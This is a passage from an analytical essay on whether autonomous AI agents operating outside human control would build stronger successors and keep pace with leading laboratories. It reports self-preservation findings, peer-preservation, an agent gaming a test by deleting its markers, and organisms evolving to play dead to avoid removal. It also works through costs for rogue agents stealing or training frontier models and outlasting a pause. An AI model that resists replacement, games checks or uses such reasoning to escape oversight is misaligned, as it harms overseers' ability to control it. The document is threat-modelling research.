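*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested how five open-weight models choose in such cases. Two of the models have about 30 billion weights each, and each would fit on one data-centre chip. In one scenario, the model has developed a much more capable successor and will retire once the successor is running. In 96% of answers, the unmodified models set the successor to follow the human operator.

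Hao and Ho then fine-tuned copies of each model on statements about what the word "I" refers to. The statements contained no preferences or intentions, but training on them greatly changed the models' answers.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Makes a stronger successor its continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% | 4% |
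| Its weights | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 43% |

The unmodified models showed little of the attachment that Salib's argument depends on, and were slightly more willing to give way to an unrelated model than to an identical one. Models also do not necessarily treat each other as rivals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested acted to protect another model. But a small amount of fine-tuning can create an attachment. A model that then identifies with its preferences would usually reject an unrelated replacement, while one that identifies with its goal would accept it about half the time.

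These were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and refusing to build the successor was not among the answers. They are better evidence about whom a model would want its successor to serve than about whether it would refuse to build one. Agents in hiding might also have no operator to hand a successor to.

An agent might also fail to foresee the danger of a stronger successor. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain the risk that one AI poses to another, so a modest agent in 2026 can presumably do so too. But explaining a risk when asked is easier than remembering it in the middle of a job. Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, lost track of an attendance policy it had written itself. A similar agent might compare models by price and test score, as it would compare servers, and switch to the best one without considering what the new model would do with the agent's accounts.

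### Small changes and unrelated successors

Some upgrades change very little. Better notes and software don't change the model's weights, and an adapter increases their number by less than 1%. An agent can test itself with and without the adapter and remove it if something seems wrong. Salib accepts that running the same model on faster hardware would be relatively safe. truepath, in *truepath's shortform*, suspects that alignment is much easier for an AI expanding its own abilities than for one creating a new kind of mind. This seems right for a narrow skill such as filling in tax forms.

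Small changes can add up, however. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), a theoretical paper, finds that an agent that optimises imperfectly can lose its original goals exponentially fast by repeatedly modifying itself. If each upgrade kept 98% of what the agent cared about, about half would be left after 35 upgrades.

Testing each new version helps only if the test is good. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code. One descendant got a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. Similarly, a population that screened its successors for loyalty could end up with one that had only learned to pass the test. Alternatively, each system could help build the next only if the next will follow the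 same rule. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers this as a way for governments to limit what AI systems help to build, and judges that it would be extremely hard to make the rule last over many generations.

An agent can download a newer open-weight model at almost no cost, but doing so replaces every weight. The old agent's instructions, notes and accounts carry over, while the new model's dispositions come from whichever company trained it. If modest agents were persuaded by Salib's argument, they should hesitate more over this upgrade than over fine-tuning. In practice, they may see it as a routine software update.

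A stolen frontier model would also retain its developer's training, which wouldn't make it loyal to the agents that stole it. It might refuse to help them or try to alert its developer. The agents would have some control, since they would write its instructions, choose what it saw and run its servers. They could also fine-tune away its refusals, but that wouldn't necessarily make it loyal to them. They would want it for their hardest work, such as managing money and keeping intruders out, which would give it the access it needed to take over.

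Agents that trained a model from scratch could choose its data and rewards, which would give them more influence over its goals. However, the model could still learn goals they didn't intend.

A disloyal successor would be bad for the agents, but that should not reassure anyone else. Even if it immediately deleted the agents that had stolen it, a frontier model would still be running outside its developer's control.

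### When standing still is dangerous

The AI Salib describes can wait to build a stronger successor until it has solved alignment. Agents in hiding may not be able to wait, because both their competitors and the people hunting them get better models every few months.

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of surviving the year as it is, but could build a successor with an 80% chance of surviving. If the agent cares only about its goals, building the successor is worthwhile as long as the chance that the successor shares those goals is above 20/80, or 25%. An agent with a 90% chance of surviving would do better not to build the successor, even if the successor were certain to share its goals.

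Not every agent would be so desperate. An agent that identified with its weights would have little to fear from deletion if it ran on an open-weight model, since thousands of people already have the same file. But an agent that cared about a particular business or owner could lose what it cared about when its server went down.

### One copy that does not hold back

Salib expects AIs to be better than people at agreeing not to build something dangerous. They might show each other their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and only a few AIs would be able to improve themselves at first.

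A population of modest agents has the initial advantage that its members are copies of one another. But it may have thousands of members, and they gradually diverge as they collect different notes, instructions and adapters. Their outputs are also partly random. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of trying to build a stronger successor in a given year, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would try.

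The others might then have a reason to follow. Conitzer analyses a game in which two parties, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start self-improvement. A party that starts gets a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *r* to both. If the damage from two projects adds up, each party gains 1 − *r* by starting, whatever the other does. When *r* is between 0.5 and 1, both start, although both would be better off if neither did. When *r* is above 1, neither starts.

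The result changes if one project does as much damage as two. With *r* = 1.5, a party that starts gets −0.5 whatever the other does. A party that holds back gets 0 if the other also holds back, but −1.5 if the other starts. Starting is therefore better for a party that puts the chance of the other starting above one in three. If the rest of the population counts as the other party, the 39% above already exceeds that threshold. Agents that reasoned this way could abandon their restraint even if each copy had only a very small chance of starting.

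The harm one such copy could do depends on the cost of the upgrade. A single agent can download a new model, or fine-tune its own for tens of dollars. It can't pay for a training run costing hundreds of millions, so the agents that hold back could block that run by refusing to contribute. Theft falls between these cases, because one agent could attempt it alone but would need about 160 H100s to run the stolen model.

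### The argument from selection

Segerie's point about selection is a reason to expect restraint to disappear even if most agents start with it. If upgraded agents make more copies of themselves, cautious agents would become a small minority over time, even if none of them changed its mind. Selection would act on goals as well as abilities. Segerie cites a simulation in which digital organisms evolved to play dead when researchers were about to remove them.

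Critics reply that selection is slow compared with deliberate design. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that training can change an AI agent's weights directly and that its software can be rewritten almost at will, so the agent doesn't have to wait for better variants to replicate more than worse ones.

Lo and Zhao estimate the difference with a model in which the environment changes and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that now works best. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to recover 99% of the growth the population is losing. If the others can also learn and pass on what they have learned, recovery takes 22 generations. If they also generate and test one new variant in each generation, it takes 6.2. If a generation lasts three days, selection alone takes about 14 months and the fastest method takes about 19 days.

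Selection is slow in this example partly because the favoured type grows only about 8% faster per generation than the rest. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also finds that selection can take many generations when the favoured type is rare or its advantage is small. An agent running a much better model might have a far larger advantage. If upgraded agents multiplied twice as fast as the others, they would go from one in 10,000 to half the population in about 13 generations, or 40 days.

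Selection doesn't guarantee progress when agents design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs whose descendants may have little in common with them. In this model, reproductive success can fall to zero because a successful AI may design poor successors. It rises to the highest level within reach if success has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of exact copies. Harris assumes that people decide which AIs get computing power, whereas agents in hiding would depend on their income and on not being caught. But such agents can copy their own weights exactly, so a population could keep a working version while a few members tried to build stronger successors.

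## Keeping pace with the leading laboratories

Agents willing to build a stronger successor would have to catch up with leading laboratories that release a better model every few months. Commenters on the 2024 post in which Segerie warned about such agents mainly disputed whether they could do this. The answer depends partly on whether the laboratories keep developing models as fast as they can.

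### The 2024 exchange

Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that once nobody could fully remove the agents, they would gradually become more capable. A commenter replied that to stay relevant, the agents would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less computing power, while people were trying to shut them down. If they grew big enough to spend a lot of money, they would also have to fool the police. The commenter thought a superintelligence could do all this, but that agents of roughly human ability probably couldn't. The commenter was more worried about the millions of other models that companies would be deploying, some of them to do AI research.

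Segerie answered that the agents might not need to keep up, because they could continue if the laboratories paused. In Segerie's view, the important question was how long the agents would take to become dangerous. Another commenter mostly agreed with the critic but shared this worry about a slowdown, because the agents would supply their own labour, whereas human AI projects need staff, whom the authorities can find. This commenter guessed that quite powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

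Another reply defended a narrower claim, that agents of about human ability might be hard to eliminate even if the world tried. Its writer didn't expect them to get 5% of the world's chips or to rival a large company, but thought they could buy or rent enough chips to survive. A week earlier, another commenter had rented three servers with eight H100s each without an identity check.

The critic replied that a world able to pause AI development could easily hold back the agents too. The critic compared the agents to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea would be a real problem, but it would keep falling further behind, and the two big powers could deal with it if they ever settled their own race.

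Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different claims. The critic disputed the relative claim, that the agents would match the leading laboratories of the day. Segerie needed only the absolute claim, that the agents would eventually reach some fixed and dangerous level of capability. Both could be right. Since 2024, researchers have measured several of the quantities involved.

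### The falling price of a fixed capability

The absolute claim gets easier to satisfy every year because training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how quickly they improve. Models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, so no single test can measure progress over a long period. The paper therefore uses a statistical model to put many models and tests on one scale, even when the models never took the same test. It then uses data on training computation to separate the effect of bigger runs from the effect of better methods. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, which has the same title, the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

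Suppose that a dollar also buys 1.37 times as much computation each year. If a capability costs *C*₀ today, its cost after *t* years is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / (6 × 1.37)^*t*.

At $2 per chip-hour, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $140 million. A developer who knew the latest methods could match the result for $17 million after one year and $2 million after two. An operation earning $5.7 million a year, as Christina Chapman's laptop farm did, could afford to match it after about 18 months.

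Cheaper chips are the less reliable source of savings. H100 rental prices rose in 2026, and Nvidia's newer B200 costs more per operation at November prices. Even if chips got no cheaper, the cost of the run would fall steeply, to $23 million after one year and $3.9 million after two.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three earlier estimates, in which the cost of a given capability halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. The author thinks their agreement is a coincidence. Two concern training, and the author considers both misleading. The third concerns the cost of running models, and the author attributes most of that improvement to companies distilling their best models into smaller ones.

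Other evidence points to a faster rate for followers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how much less computation developers need each year to match a capability level that somebody has already reached. It finds a 16-fold or 60-fold annual reduction from the same data, depending on how it averages the trends. Its author expects about a 20-fold reduction in the coming year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

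| Yearly gain from better methods | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of MIRI's range) | $51 million | $19 million |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | $17 million | $2.1 million |
| 20-fold (MIRI's central guess) | $5.1 million | $190,000 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's highest estimate) | $1.7 million | $21,000 |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post objected that the high estimates come mainly from including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. DeepSeek-V3 shows how easy it is to catch up with such models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run used slower chips and took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek released it only five months after Meta released Llama.

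A follower gains less when the leader is already efficient. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests that Anthropic is, so an efficiency gain of 60-fold a year looks too high for anyone trying to match Claude. But even the twofold rate would cut the compute needed by 87% in two years.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why this worries people. Soon after the best models can help a novice make a biological weapon, novices might be able to afford to train such a model themselves. Whether that happens depends on the rate, so the spread between 2-fold and 200-fold matters a lot.

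A population of agents with a thousand H100s would reach today's frontier capability soonest by waiting before training anything. A 10²⁶ FLOP run started today would take it eight years. If training methods become six times more efficient each year and the population waits *t* years before starting, the whole project takes *t* + 8/6^*t* years, which is shortest when *t* is about one and a half. The agents would wait 18 months, train for about six and a half months, and finish in about two years instead of eight.

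These figures assume that the agents know the methods. If they learned everything a year late, they would pay each year what the best-informed developers had paid the year before. The figures also leave out the cost of experiments. If final training runs took the same share of research computing as at OpenAI in 2024, a $17 million run would mean spending nearly $180 million on computing in total, though a follower could skip some of the experiments.

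### How far behind a self-trained model would be

The relative claim can be put in the same terms. "Effective computing" means training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose a laboratory has *R* times as much of it as the population, and that both amounts grow *g*-fold a year. The laboratory passed the population's present level *L* years ago, where *g*^*L* = *R*, so the lag is

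*L* = ln *R* / ln *g*.

A reasonable range for *g* is 15 to 30. Multiplying a sixfold improvement in methods by the 2.6-fold yearly growth in the world's AI computing power gives about 16. The higher figure fits a leading laboratory. Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You's estimates. Multiplying fourfold spending growth by a 1.37-fold improvement in chips' value for money and the same sixfold improvement in methods gives 33.

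With a hundredth of the laboratory's computing power, the agents would be 1.4 to 1.7 years behind even if they knew every method the laboratory did. Assuming they have a hundredth is also generous, because they would have to spend about $400 million a year. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, up from $433 million in 2023. At the November price, that budget would rent around 1.55 million H100s. The table compares populations of several sizes with that number.

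| The population's chips | Rent per year | Anthropic's advantage | Lag with equal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 H100s, or two million hijacked television boxes | none if hijacked | 39,000 times | 3.1 to 3.9 years |
| 1,000 H100s | $26 million | 1,550 times | 2.2 to 2.7 years |
| 15,500 H100s | $400 million | 100 times | 1.4 to 1.7 years |
| 29,000 H100s | $750 million | 53 times | 1.2 to 1.5 years |

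In early December, the best downloadable model was only 93 days behind the frontier. The agents would need between two fifths and a half of Anthropic's computing power to stay that close by training their own models. Even a model small enough for a consumer graphics card, perhaps a year behind the frontier, would be better than any that agents with 29,000 chips could train. Agents trying to keep pace with the laboratories would therefore download other people's models.

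The table also assumes that the population's hardware grows as fast as the laboratory's. If the population kept the same chips while its methods improved sixfold a year, it would make only as much progress each year as the laboratory makes in six to eight months, and would fall further behind.

This model assumes that all of a laboratory's extra chips go into larger training runs, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many don't. A thousand H100s can do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, an eighth of a 10²⁶ run. If the laboratories kept to runs of that size and improved only their methods, the lag would be ln 8 / ln 6 years, or about 14 months. However, the laboratories would use their other chips to find new methods, and agents that learned those methods a year late would be about 26 months behind, similar to the lag in the table.

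Falling behind the leading laboratories also reduces the agents' income, so whether they can reach a fixed level of capability depends partly on whether they keep pace. A participant in a 2026 forum discussion pointed out that anyone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have become a millionaire, while a business built on GPT-3 today would quickly lose to competitors using better models for the same idea. Agents that fell two years behind would be more capable than today's agents but might still earn less.

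### What automated research changes

This arithmetic might not apply to agents that can do AI research themselves. The best evidence on how much such research speeds up AI progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with most of the acceleration.

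The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern. Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

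Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

1. Capability depends on both methods and training computation. If only methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the total.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips doesn't change, progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it therefore takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.
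3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour.

Cotra estimates an increase of perhaps tenfold, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put the increase at about twelvefold. Thomas Kwa gives a more cautious estimate in a July entry in METR's *Notes*. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and argues that this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

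When AI adds to a laboratory's labour, it becomes harder for agents to make up for missing chips with extra labour of their own. If AI has multiplied the laboratory's labour by ten, the agents would need ten times as much labour as before to match its pace. They would also have to rely on weaker models for that labour, because Anthropic's researchers use internal models that nobody outside the company can download.

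Researchers disagree about whether automated research could sustain itself without more chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing drives progress in methods, which rules out runaway improvement from software alone. METR was studying a company with more than a million H100-equivalents, so its finding doesn't show that research could keep accelerating on a thousand.

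If progress became twice as fast for everyone, agents with a hundredth of a leading laboratory's computing power would be eight to ten months behind it instead of 1.4 to 1.7 years. The shorter lag would be misleading, because the laboratory would still have 100 times as much effective computing. Downloading the best open model would also become less attractive. Its 93-day lag corresponds to a gap of 2.0 to 2.4 times in effective computing at the old pace, but four to nearly six times at twice the pace.

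The acceleration may also be further along than the public record suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra notes that extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year. In that case the agents would be irrelevant, because the laboratories would have reached superintelligence first. One of Segerie's commenters remarked in 2024 that this is not a very comforting reason to stop worrying about the agents.

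### What a coordinated slowdown would do

Leading laboratories are already taking or proposing steps to slow down. In the discussion on backslashN's thread, Nesov mentions a large training run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a model could keep improving at science or coding while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

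Any limit of this kind binds only the companies that accept it. If the leading laboratories stopped improving their models while developers of open-weight models carried on, the open models would catch up in about three months, and the agents could download them. If the laboratories halved their pace instead, catching up would take about six months. Both estimates are probably too short, because open-weight developers learn a good deal from the laboratories' closed models and would have less to copy.

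If a slowdown also covered open releases, the agents would have only the last published model and whatever they could train themselves. The next table shows how long a population with a hundredth of a laboratory's computing power would take to match the frontier if it stopped advancing. The 1.5-fold rate is a guess at how fast methods might improve if the laboratories stopped most of their research.

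| Yearly improvement in methods the agents can use | Time if their chips stay the same | Time if their chips double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 4.2 years |
| None | never | 6.6 years |

A one-year pause would be safe under all of these assumptions, but a five-year pause would be safe only if methods stopped improving, or if they improved slowly and the agents couldn't get many more chips.

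The kind of slowdown therefore matters as much as its length. Tadepalli argues that the importance of experiments favours rules that limit computing for research. Such rules would also slow the spread of new methods to everyone else, and the model that Whitfill and colleagues use is consistent with this. Plan A would have the opposite effect, because making algorithmic advances public would give the agents the knowledge that Anthropic now redacts.

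A pause might even make chips easier to get, because the laboratories would need fewer for training. Rental prices would fall unless the laboratories used the spare chips to serve customers.

The critic's claim that a world able to pause could also throttle the agents is strongest for large training runs. To enforce a pause, governments would already have to inspect the companies that own or rent out thousands of chips at a time, the same companies the agents would need. The claim is much weaker if throttling means removing every agent, because that would take action in dozens of countries against servers and home computers that look like millions of others. Another of the 2024 commenters put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at only about 60%, and knew of no law anywhere against their existence.

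For a pause to hold, governments would have to keep the population of agents small, though they wouldn't have to remove every one. The population they could allow would shrink every year as methods improved. If inspectors held the agents to 1,000 H100s while methods improved sixfold a year and spread freely, those chips would match 6,000 H100s using today's methods after one year and 36,000 after two. In under two years, they would pass the 29,000 needed for a 100-day frontier run. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, that would take about eight years.
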